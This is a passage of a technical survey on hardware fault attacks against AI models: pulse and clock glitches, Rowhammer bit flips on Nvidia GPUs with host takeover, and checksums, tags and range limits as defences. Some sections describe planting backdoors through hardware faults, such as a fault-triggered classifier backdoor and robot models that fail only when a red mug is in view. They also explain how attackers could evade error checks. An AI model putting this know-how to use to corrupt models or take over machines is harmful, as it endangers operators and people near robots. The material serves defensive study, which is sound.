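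Pulses caused collapses about as often when the stick was idle with a model loaded as when it was in use, so an attacker who only wants to ruin the model doesn't need to time the pulse.

An attacker who can make the classifier fail may not be able to choose which wrong answer it gives. In 12 of the 22 collapses in accuracy examined in detail, the classifier gave the same answer for every picture, but that answer varied between trials even with the same pulse settings. In the other ten, the answers still varied from picture to picture but were mostly wrong.

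The collapse rate also depended heavily on position. When the researchers tried 2,750 random positions around the idle stick's chip, only three pulses caused a clear collapse. They had removed the casing, and the damaging pulses mostly came from within half a millimetre of the chip's package. The results all come from one stick, so the sensitive spots may differ on another.

### Steering the answer with the clock

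Clock glitches have given researchers more control over a model's answer. In *Derailed* (2024), Ordoñez and Yang attacked three image classifiers running on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. The chip calculated the final scores for 1,000 classes in order, up to 16 at a time, so the timing of the glitch determined which scores it changed.

Across 30,000 pictures, the attack moved 81% of one classifier's answers into the chosen group of classes, and 92% and 93% of the other two classifiers' answers. A group of 16 classes would normally receive about 1.6% of the answers. The attacker could choose the group but not a class within it, which might be enough to make a robot mistake a person for some kind of household object.

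Ordoñez and Yang call this a black-box attack because the attacker needs no knowledge of the model's structure or weights. But the attacker had extensive access to the hardware. The researchers built the glitch circuit into the same FPGA as the classifier, and the classifier's circuit signalled when each calculation began. They could also watch the answers and adjust the timing. An outsider with a sealed device would need another way to do all of this.

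In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) aimed a single clock glitch at argmax, the last step of their classifier, which also ran on an FPGA. The classifier compared the scores one after another, and the glitch made it skip a chosen class without changing any score. This worked in 80% to 87% of attempts. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. The reduced accuracies probably apply only to pictures of the attacked class, since they equal 94.7% minus the success rate and the attack did not affect other classes.

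Malik and colleagues call their attack targeted, but Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* that the target is the class the model misses. In research on adversarial examples, "targeted" usually means that the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives. Hiding pedestrians from a robot requires control only over which class the model misses, whereas making the robot read a stop sign as a particular speed limit requires control over the answer the model gives.

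Hommes and colleagues achieved the second kind by training the model beforehand to give a chosen answer whenever a particular fault pattern appeared in its intermediate values. The model behaved normally until an electromagnetic pulse or voltage glitch on a microcontroller created that pattern. Defences that search the input picture for a suspicious mark cannot detect the trigger, because it never appears there. However, the attacker needs access to the model before its owner installs it and to the device afterwards.

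### Four number formats

Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, compared four formats for storing a model's weights, two floating-point formats with 32 and 16 bits per weight and two integer formats with 8 and 4 bits. They loaded four image classifiers, 4 megabytes at a time, onto a separate memory chip and hit the chip with one electromagnetic pulse. At the most sensitive spot, a pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes. They then put each damaged piece back into its model and measured the model's accuracy on 4,096 pictures.

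The largest model, VGG-11, normally identifies about 68% of the pictures correctly in every format. The table gives its accuracy after damage to one piece.

| Format | First piece damaged | Middle piece damaged | Last piece damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| 8-bit integer | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| 4-bit integer | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

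Integers did better than floating-point numbers because their range is limited. A pulse cannot push an 8-bit weight above 127, but it can corrupt the exponent of a floating-point weight and make the value enormous. In one model, weights that had been between −1.04 and 0.76 reached as far as 10^38 in either direction. A single weight that large can dominate everything the network calculates afterwards.

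The 32-bit version of VGG-11 filled 127 pieces, so each pulse hit less than 1% of the model, yet still destroyed it. The 8-bit integer version filled only 32 pieces, so each pulse hit about 3% of it, but it withstood the pulses better.

The protection was far from complete. 8-bit VGG-11 kept the roughly 70% accuracy reported in the paper's abstract only when the damage was to the middle. ResNet-18, a much smaller classifier, filled three pieces in its 8-bit form, and its accuracy fell to between 0.07% and 6.37%. A designer who chooses 8-bit weights to save memory also gets some extra resistance, but cannot rely on it for a small model.

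The ranking may also depend on the chip. These pulses often set all or nearly all the bits in a byte to 1, which is especially harmful to floating-point numbers. *FATCAT* (2026), a study of faults on edge devices (computers that run models close to where people use them), predicts that fault patterns will differ between platforms. Memory encryption can turn a fault into 16 random bytes, so without it, fewer bytes may change and fewer weights may become extremely large.

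The memory results differ from those of Ordoñez and Yang, who found that faults did the most harm near the end of the network, but the two studies caused different amounts of damage. Ordoñez and Yang's glitches lasted only a few clock cycles and caused limited errors, which later layers could absorb. Breier and colleagues damaged a large share of the weights in one part of the model. Such extensive damage at the beginning spoils the input to every later layer, while at the end it may affect only some of the scores. An engineer deciding which layers to protect first needs to know which kind of fault is more likely.

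### From the bench to a sealed product

Fault injection can work outside the laboratory. Breier and Hou consider it practical in many situations, especially when the attacker can hold the device. They note that voltage glitches from a board costing about $30 broke the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. Liu and colleagues list attacks on smart meters, a Starlink satellite terminal, the Nintendo Switch, car control units and cryptocurrency wallets.

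They are weaker evidence about attacks on an AI model's decisions. An attacker trying to bypass a security check on a stolen device can fail hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, 200 independent attempts have about a 94% chance of at least one success.

An attacker who wants a delivery robot to fail to detect a particular pedestrian can act only at the moment that pedestrian steps out, so a 1.4% chance of success is of little use. A failed attempt may also crash the computer and stop the robot.

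Timing is another obstacle. In the experiments by Gaine and colleagues, the microcontroller sent a signal that triggered the equipment. The researchers suggest that an attacker could instead recognise the program's loops from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, but they left this for later work. With a sealed product, the attacker also faces a casing, an unfamiliar program, and perhaps a tamper alarm or a chip that detects faults. Practising on an identical product helps the attacker understand the program and position the coil, but someone still has to open the robot on the street.

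A lasting fault is therefore a more realistic threat to a robot than a perfectly timed one. Someone who opened the robot while it was parked could fire a single pulse, close the casing and leave. If the robot's chip behaved like the idle Neural Compute Stick, a pulse at a sensitive spot would have about a one-in-four chance of making its model almost always wrong. Reloading the model at the start of every journey would remove such a fault, but not one caused during the journey.

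Researchers have mostly tested hardware much simpler than a robot's main computer. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier studies of physical faults in neural networks. Eleven used microcontrollers, four used FPGAs, one used the memory chip described above and one used the Neural Compute Stick. But *FATCAT*, published in November 2026, demonstrates attacks on two current edge devices with encrypted memory. Encryption stops an attacker from choosing a weight's new value, but the attacker can still corrupt it.

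### Data-centre accelerators

None of the 17 studies tested a data-centre accelerator, the kind of processor that runs the largest models. These chips are hard to reach, and a heat sink usually covers them, which leaves little room for a coil half a millimetre from the package. Breier and colleagues expect the chips' spread-out memory and built-in error correction to change which faults occur. But *FATCAT* points out that a graphics processor must decrypt weights and inputs before calculating with them, and that error correction can miss some faults. An insider with time alone at a machine might exploit these weaknesses, though none of the studies tried this.

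Attackers can inject faults through software without touching the machine. Many processors let programs adjust their voltage and clock speed to save energy, and an attacker who controls those settings can push a chip outside its safe range. Ordoñez and Yang cite an attack that lowered the voltage of Nvidia graphics processors this way and reduced a model's accuracy by around 70%. The attacker needed complete knowledge of the model and access to the voltage controls, which a cloud company can withhold from its customers.

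Customers who share one FPGA also share its power supply, which makes them harder to isolate from one another. One customer's circuit can suddenly draw so much current that the voltage dips for everyone. *DeepStrike* (2021) used this effect to attack another customer's neural network and, according to Ordoñez and Yang, reduced the network's accuracy by at most 14%. *Neighbors From Hell* (2020) demonstrated a similar attack on a modern Intel FPGA. The attacking circuit used clock gating, an ordinary way to save power by switching parts of a chip on and off, and conventional checks of customers' designs could not detect it.

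Running the victim's circuit at a lower clock speed would help, because a longer T_clk leaves more time to spare when the voltage dips, but it would also slow the customer's answers even when nobody is attacking. Giving each customer a whole FPGA costs more but removes the neighbour who could cause the dip.

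## Bit flips in the memory that holds a model

Software can also disturb a memory chip without a coil or control over the chip's voltage. One such technique, Rowhammer, usually changes scattered single bits, whereas an electromagnetic pulse can corrupt many bytes at once. How much harm a changed bit does depends on its position and on the number format.

### One flip, worked through

A 16-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent and ten give the mantissa, which holds the digits. The value of an ordinary number is

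(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + mantissa/1,024)

A weight of 0.5 has a sign of 0, an exponent of 14 and a mantissa of 0, because 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. In binary, the exponent is 01110. Flipping its top bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit instead changes the weight to about 0.5005.

Most weights lie between −2 and 2, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, unless the weight's size is between 1 and 2, in which case the result is infinity or an invalid value. Many language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16 (BF16), which has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

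An 8-bit integer format stores each weight as a whole number q between −128 and 127 and multiplies it by a scale s shared by a group of weights. If the largest weight in the group is 0.635, s is 0.635/127, or 0.005, and a weight of 0.5 becomes q = 100. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes q from 100 to −28 and the weight from 0.5 to −0.14. This change of 128 steps of size s, or 0.64, is the largest that a single flip in q can cause, because flipping any other bit of q moves the weight by at most 64 steps.

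### Why random flips do little and chosen ones do a lot

A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights contains 56 billion bits. Each weight contributes one term to a long sum, so a bounded error in one weight usually makes little difference. Random errors also push the result in different directions.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how bit flips affect models that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into robot movements. In one 8-bit model, where a typical movement measures 0.8, 300 random flips shifted the commanded movements by about 0.004, while three deliberately chosen flips shifted them by 0.83.

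The attacker calculates which bit flips would be harmful. The gradient of a weight, which developers also compute during training, measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that weight. The attacker estimates the damage by multiplying the gradient by the change that a flip would cause in the weight. A flip that moves a weight by 0.64 shifts the output by about 1.3 if the gradient is 2, but by only 0.00006 if the gradient is 0.0001. The attacker needs a copy of the model to do this, so a model whose weights anyone can download is easier to attack this way.

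Random flips are more dangerous in floating-point models. In a 16-bit format, one bit in 16 is the top exponent bit, so ten random flips have a 48% chance of hitting at least one such bit. A BF16 version of Gao and colleagues' model produced invalid numbers after ten or more random flips. The common finding that random flips are harmless therefore applies mainly to integer models.

### Rowhammer, refresh and error correction

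A computer's main memory consists of DRAM chips, which hold each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read anything in it. Each time, a little charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows. Charge also leaks by itself, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens certain rows so often between refreshes that a cell in a neighbouring row loses its value. The program never writes to that cell, so the rules that keep one program out of another's memory do not prevent the flip.

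Newer memory is more prone to bit flips. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of times a row of memory had to be opened to cause a flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3 to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4.

Memory makers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip tracks rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly overloaded this tracking by accessing other rows.

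Error-correcting code (ECC) deals with flips that happen anyway. The type in Nvidia's workstation cards adds one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data. Any two valid patterns of data and check bits differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the stored pattern is still closest to the original, so the hardware can restore it. After two flips, it is equally close to more than one valid pattern, so the hardware can report the error but not repair it. Three flips can bring it within one bit of a different valid pattern. The hardware then flips that bit too and records a successful repair, causing silent data corruption.

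### GPUHammer: one flip ruins a model

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto made the first Rowhammer flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. It has 48 GB of GDDR6 graphics memory. They hammered four banks, or sections of a memory chip, for about 30 hours each and found only eight flips.

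Those few flips were enough to ruin image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, and the attacker arranged for part of the victim's model to land on a vulnerable bit. Because the attacker could not choose the weight, the researchers tried 50 positions for each model and reported the worst result. One flip reduced the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 from 80% to 0.1%, and that of four other classifiers to no more than 0.1%. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

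The effect depended on the bit's position. Two of the four flips the researchers tried hit a top exponent bit, and both had this effect. The other two hit the mantissa and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The direction of the flip also matters, since a top exponent bit that is 0 can only do damage by becoming 1. None of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models in that format kept most of their accuracy.

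ECC was off in these tests and would have corrected all eight flips. Nvidia confirmed the problem and in July 2025 advised customers to turn ECC on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from seven lines, including Nvidia's Jetson computers for robots and other devices.

ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card, and Lin and colleagues found that it slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Some cloud companies therefore leave it off by default.

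### GPUBreach: from one program to the whole machine

An attacker who can flip bits may do more harm by targeting the GPU's page tables than the model's weights, as Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) did in *GPUBreach*. Page tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, and the GPU stores them in the same memory as ordinary data. Flipping a bit in the attacker's own page table can make an entry point to another page table. The attacker can then rewrite that second table to reach any part of the GPU's memory.

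On an A6000, the researchers used this access to copy a language model's weights and to steal secret keys from an encryption library. They also changed one instruction in a mathematical library that many models use, which reduced accuracy from as high as 80% to 0%. The weights stayed intact, so checking only them would not have revealed the tampering.

The researchers then took control of the host machine. The driver, the software that manages the GPU from the main processor, trusted certain data that the GPU could write. By corrupting this data, an ordinary program gained full administrator rights. The attack worked even with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, because the driver's data lay in a part that the GPU was allowed to use.

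GPUHammer required the attacker and victim to share a card, but this attack also threatens a company that doesn't share its machines, if someone can run a malicious program on one of them. The attack works only if ECC is off and a common memory-sharing feature is on. The researchers didn't test it on cards divided between customers by hardware, or in Nvidia's confidential-computing mode. Nvidia replied that it might update its 2025 notice.

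### GPUThor: more flips than ECC can handle

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, the same card model that had yielded 16 in the GPUHammer tests a year earlier. The increase came mainly from opening the attacking rows more often between refreshes while still evading the chip's tracking. Across four card models, the attack produced about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with up to 550,000 for the best attacks on DDR4 main memory. With so many flips, some fall close enough together to exceed what ECC can correct.

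The researchers then turned ECC on and attacked four banks of an A6000. They recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, about one for every hour of hammering. Each error stopped every program on the card and forced a reset. If a cloud server takes 18 minutes to recover, an attack at this rate would keep it offline for about five and a half hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to produce, the card reported that it qualified for replacement as defective.

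ECC wrongly reported one triple bit flip as successfully repaired. Lin and colleagues used that flip to gain administrator rights on the host machine with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Detected errors could also be dangerous, because programs on the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after the error and could still use the corrupted data. That was long enough to take over the host if its IOMMU was off. Finding suitable bits took about four days, but the attack itself took less than two minutes.

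The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the takeover works on all four card models with ECC on, but the paper supports this only for the A6000. The other three were rented from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on.

ECC still helps protect a model's accuracy. In the A6000 test, 94 of the 95 errors that ECC could not repair caused a crash, which is much easier to notice than a model giving wrong answers. The other error passed unnoticed. But an attacker who gains administrator rights no longer needs Rowhammer to change the weights, so a company that rents out shared GDDR6 cards cannot rely on ECC alone.

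In August 2026, Nvidia issued a new notice that, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, recommends ECC, an IOMMU, monitoring of memory errors and restrictions on untrusted programs. Monitoring should help because failed attacks usually leave a record of corrected errors. However, Lin and colleagues found that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops. They also suggest stronger ECC and memory that counts how often each row opens, which mostly require new hardware.

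### Which cards are vulnerable

The table combines the GPUHammer and GPUThor tests. GDDR6X is a faster variant of GDDR6. HBM is the stacked memory that Nvidia uses in many data-centre processors, including those that run the largest models.

| Card | Memory | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Tested with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5000 | GDDR6 | 377,552 | no |
| A6000 | GDDR6 | 114,488 | yes, and the attack worked |
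| A4500 | GDDR6 | 75,024 | no |
| A4000 | GDDR6 | 72,768 | no |
| RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 | none found | no |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | none found | no |
| A30, A100 | HBM2, HBM2e | none found | no |

All four vulnerable cards belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. The other cards may have a better refresh defence or less sensitive cells, or may need a different attack. The A6000 looked only slightly vulnerable in 2025, so finding no bit flips on a card is weak evidence that it is safe.

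None of these studies tested an H100 or an RTX 5090. The memory chips in both GPUs have built-in ECC that can hide single flips, although several flips close together might still get through. Giving each customer a whole GPU prevents direct attacks on another customer's weights, but it does not prevent a takeover of the host.

### Flips in language models

Many studies of language models change the stored bits in software and assume that Rowhammer could do the same. These simulations show what a flip would do, but not whether an attacker could cause it.

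Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, looked for bit flips that make a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. In their example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first American president but answers unrelated questions correctly. The method adds one flip at a time and avoids those that harm the model's other answers. It needed fewer than 50 flips, but it also requires a copy of the model's weights. Breaking a model takes fewer flips, and Guo and colleagues cite a study in which one flip severely damaged a language model with about 14 billion weights. Other research has found that flips can weaken a model's safety training.

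An attacker can also disrupt a language model through its working memory. As the model reads a text, it stores intermediate results in a key–value cache to avoid recalculating them. Many services begin every request with the same instructions, and the server keeps one shared copy of the results for those instructions. A bit flip in that copy can affect every later request that uses it.

In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) simulated such flips in an 8-billion-weight model. They avoided the top exponent bit because flipping it often made the answers incoherent, which would have revealed the fault. The table shows what happened to previously correct answers, averaged over 30 separate flips of the top mantissa bit.

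| Task | Answer changed | Answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 13% | 0.29% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% |

In programming and reasoning tasks, most changes to the model's answers were harmless, because the model still reached a correct answer in different words or through different steps. Trivia answers changed much less often, but more than half of those changes made the answer wrong.

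The 3.8% for reasoning overstates the harm from the flip. Even without a flip, 1.5% of the answers became wrong when the server grouped the requests differently, because this slightly alters the arithmetic. The flip itself probably caused closer to 2 percentage points of the errors. For a service that answers a million questions a day, that could still mean thousands of extra errors.

Nearly all the errors caused by the bit flips were on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway, so they looked like ordinary mistakes and gave readers little reason to suspect the hardware. Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached data itself.

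In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made real Rowhammer flips in the server's main memory, targeting the software that prepares calculations and sends them to the GPU. A single flip in this software's code can reverse one of the choices it constantly makes, such as whether to reuse a fast program that it has already compiled. The serving software is public, so the attacker can study it without knowing anything about the model.

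In four language models, some bit flips made the output gibberish. Others left every word correct but made the answer take 97 to 125 times as long, so an answer that normally takes 2 seconds would take more than 3 minutes. Checking the answers would reveal no errors, and the operator might blame heavy traffic while paying for the extra computing time. ECC on the GPU cannot prevent these flips because they occur in main memory, but ECC there should correct a single flip.

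### Flips in robot models

Robots are more sensitive to small errors because each movement changes what the camera records next. In a simulation of household-style tasks, Gao and colleagues found that three chosen bit flips in an 8-bit model reduced its success rate from 88% to zero in 50 attempts. With 300 random flips, it still succeeded 80% of the time. Across four sets of tasks, one to five chosen flips were enough, and the set with the longest tasks took only one.

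The design of the model affects how many flips an attacker needs. Some robot models calculate a movement directly, while others use flow matching, which starts with random noise and refines it into a movement over several steps. The flow-matching models that Gao and colleagues tested failed completely only after about 100 to 300 chosen flips.

The researchers also tested a real robot arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. They simulated 100 bit flips by changing the weights in software rather than using Rowhammer. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with normal weights, 16 with random changes and none with chosen changes. Almost all the chosen changes were in the last layer that calculates the movement, whereas the random ones were spread over the whole model. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of choosing that layer from the effect of choosing particular bits within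 it.

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated attack in which 68 bit flips make a robot fail only when a particular object, such as a red mug, is in view. This fault would be harder to discover than one that made the robot fail every task. Most of the flips turn one of the model's internal signals into a detector for the object, and the rest amplify that signal until it disrupts the robot's movement. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time on two robot models, while their task success rate in normal scenes fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The detector was imperfect, since an orange mug also caused some failures.

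A maker could test such a robot thoroughly and still miss the fault if no test included the mug. Gao and colleagues had tried to create a similar hidden fault three months earlier, but their flips also ruined the robot's normal behaviour. Zhao and colleagues' success may not carry over to 8-bit models, because they worked with 16-bit floating-point weights, where one flip can change a value much more.

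Making these flips on a real robot would be much harder than simulating them. The attacker needs to run software on the robot's computer, and even on the A6000 in the GPUThor tests, only about one bit in 75,000 was vulnerable. To flip three particular bits, an attacker would have to get the right parts of the model into the right parts of the memory, and flipping 68 would be harder still. An attack that needs one to five flips is therefore a more plausible threat than one that needs dozens, but neither has succeeded on a robot through Rowhammer. None of the GPU studies tested a computer built for robots, although Nvidia's 2025 advice covers its Jetson line.

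Protecting a small part of the model can help. Gao and colleagues put one early layer, 3.1% of the weights, out of the attacker's reach and repeated the search for harmful bits. The model that calculates movements directly still succeeded in 60% of attempts after 100 chosen flips. When they instead protected a random part of about the same size, it succeeded in only 10% after three flips. Protecting even 14% of the part that generates movements failed on a flow-matching model, because the search found other harmful bits. Such a model needs protection for many more of its weights. For a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, storing one check byte for every eight bytes would take about 0.9 GB.

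## Detecting corrupted weights and calculations

ECC protects data in memory, but not the calculations a processor does with it. Processors also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Engineers call a wrong result silent data corruption if no hardware check reports it. The same checks can detect both accidental and deliberate faults, but an attacker who knows how a check works can try to get around it.

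### Faults that nobody intended

Bit flips caused by particles from space account for few of the faults that large operators now find. Meta (2025) puts these bit flips at about one fault per million devices and silent data corruption at about one per thousand. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that radiation may matter more if companies put data centres in space.

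Chip defects and ageing are more common causes of corrupted calculations. At least ten times as many defective chips get past factory tests as industry targets allow, according to a Google paper summarised in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Severity Of Test Escapes And SDCs Caused By Them (Google)*. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared about a year afterwards. The GPU manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits.

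Such faults occur regularly when training a large language model because training keeps thousands of processors busy for weeks. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two for its Gemini models. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, in which silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days.

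Counting interruptions misses most incidents of corrupted calculation. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million monitored GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. That is about one incident every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure.

### Why tampering is hard to recognise

A defective GPU can look healthy. Zheng and colleagues found no difference between faulty and healthy GPUs in their error registers, clock speeds or thermal limits, and ECC error counts did not rise when results were wrong. Some faults appeared every time the researchers repeated a calculation, and others appeared once in 100 million attempts. The errors also resembled software bugs. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. The model's error score jumped at different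 points in at least six runs, while the others looked normal.

An attacker who made a GPU occasionally miscalculate would leave similar traces. Engineers would probably search for a programming mistake first and eventually replace the GPU, without considering that somebody might have caused the fault.

Where a fault recurs is a better clue to whether tampering caused it. Every fault that Lei and colleagues detected could be reproduced on the same GPU, so a fault that follows a particular model or customer to new hardware is more suspect. A fault's disappearance after a restart proves little, since one of their GPUs passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later.

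The pattern of wrong bits may also help identify the cause, because Rowhammer and electromagnetic pulses leave different damage in memory. In simulations reported in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), faults inside a GPU's circuits mostly changed several bits of a result at once. Operators should save a copy of corrupted weights before reloading the model, because reloading destroys this evidence.

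### Tags on stored weights

A cryptographic tag is a short number calculated from a block of data and a secret key. The maker stores a tag with each block of weights. When the processor loads a block, it recalculates the tag and compares it with the stored one. Someone who changes a weight cannot work out the new tag without the key. A parity bit is much weaker because it records only whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so it does not detect a change that flips two bits.

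A single 64-bit tag for a whole model takes up almost no memory, but any mismatch means reloading everything. A tag for every 64 weights locates damage more precisely, but with 8-bit weights it adds 64 bits to every 512, or 12.5%.

*An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, 2023) avoids this overhead by storing the check inside the weights. The last bit of each weight becomes a parity bit, set so that the number of 1s is even. A weight of 100, or 01100100 in binary, has three 1s, so it becomes 101, or 01100101. This change has almost no effect on the model's accuracy.

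One defense gives each weight a parity check, then encrypts the weights in blocks of 64, grouping the bits that occupy the same position in each weight. If an attacker changes one encrypted bit, decryption scrambles that position in all 64 weights. Each weight then has a 50% chance of passing its parity check, so the chance that all 64 pass is 0.5^64, or about 1 in 18 billion billion.

If a GPU checks a model only when loading it, a Rowhammer flip an hour later goes undetected until the model is next loaded. A valid tag also doesn't show that a block is current. An attacker who had copied an older version of the protected weights could put it back with its tags, unless the maker had changed the key or included a version number.

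Fixed tags do not work during training because the weights change at every step. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an alternative in which software periodically compares short fingerprints of the weights across several copies of the model that train in parallel and should stay identical. These comparisons mainly find GPUs that miscalculate, and they have also found software bugs.

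### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. To get one entry of the product, the processor multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, number by number, and adds the results. Take these two matrices, with each row in its own brackets:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the whole product is

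C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The processor can work out what the columns and rows of C should add up to without using C. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by B gives the column sums, 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives the row sums, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

Suppose a fault turns the 50 into 58. The second column now adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the second row to 101 instead of 93. The error must be where they cross, and both sums are 8 too high, so the processor can subtract 8 from that entry without repeating the multiplication.

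For matrices with n rows and n columns, the product takes n³ multiplications and the expected sums take 2n². When n is 4,096, the sums add about 0.05% more multiplications. The actual overhead is higher because the GPU must also add up the entries of C and keep data for later checks. In tests by Lei and colleagues, training slowed by about 1.6% with row sums and 2.4% with both kinds of sums, including the time taken by their other checks. Checking only a sample of the multiplications reduced the slowdown to 0.86% in everyday use.

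Rounding makes the comparison harder. Between 256 and 512, for example, BF16 can store only even numbers, so the two ways of calculating a sum give slightly different results even on a healthy GPU. The check therefore needs a threshold, and it misses errors below it. Lei and colleagues reduced the problem by adding up the results inside the GPU while they still have 32-bit precision. When the results were rounded to BF16 before being added, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for similar detection. If a difference exceeds the threshold, their system repeats part of the calculation and reports a fault only if the results differ.

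An attacker is most likely to evade a threshold alarm by changing only a few numbers. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested threshold alarms combined with repeated calculations on two small language models. The combination detected 78% and 86% of faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers, but only 41% and 43% of those that corrupted ten. Missing small faults matters because a few well-chosen errors can make a robot fail.

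An attacker can also make errors cancel out. In the example above, adding 8 to the 19 and the 50 and subtracting 8 from the 22 and the 43 gives

[[27, 14], [35, 58]]

Every row and column of the altered matrix still has the right sum. A random fault would almost never produce this pattern, and published fault injection attacks are rarely precise enough to create it. The processor can guard against such changes by multiplying each column by a secret number before adding. If the secret numbers are 3 and 7, the first row should give 19 × 3 + 22 × 7 = 211, but the altered row gives 27 × 3 + 14 × 7 = 179.

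Some checksums for whole numbers keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number, so they miss errors that change a value by a multiple of that number. If the divisor is 8, for example, changing 50 to 58 leaves every remainder unchanged. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports software tests in which such a checksum detected none of these errors.

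The most serious limit of checksums is that they can't detect numbers that were changed before the multiplication. If somebody changes the 4 in A to 12, the second row of the product becomes 99 and 114, which add up to 213. The expected sum also uses the 12, so it is 3 × 11 + 12 × 15 = 213. A system therefore needs tags on its weights in addition to checksums on its calculations.

### Limits on intermediate values

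In a trained network, most intermediate results fall within a predictable range. A range limit flags or corrects any value outside it. The check is only a comparison, so it adds very little computation.

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses range limits in robots that save energy by running their processors at a lower voltage. The lower voltage causes the same kind of timing errors as a voltage glitch. The highest bits of a sum are the most likely to be wrong because they take longest to settle, so many errors are very large. *CREATE* measures the normal range in advance and adds a circuit that sets any result outside it to zero. Zero is a good replacement because most correct results are close to it. The circuit adds 0.08% to the chip's area and 0.10% to its power use.

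The main test system was a simulated agent that plays Minecraft. A language model, the planner, divides a task into steps, and a smaller model, the controller, chooses each movement. Without protection, the planner began to fail when about 2 bits in 100 million were wrong, while the controller tolerated errors up to about 1 bit in 10,000. One bad plan can misdirect hundreds of movements, but the controller can correct a bad movement at its next step. A robot maker with a limited budget should therefore protect the planner first.

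The range limit left smaller errors in place, and these still harmed the planner. A few of the planner's intermediate values are normally much larger than the rest, so the permitted range has to be wide. Xie and colleagues adjusted the weights in advance to spread these large values evenly without changing the model's answers, which allowed a narrower range.

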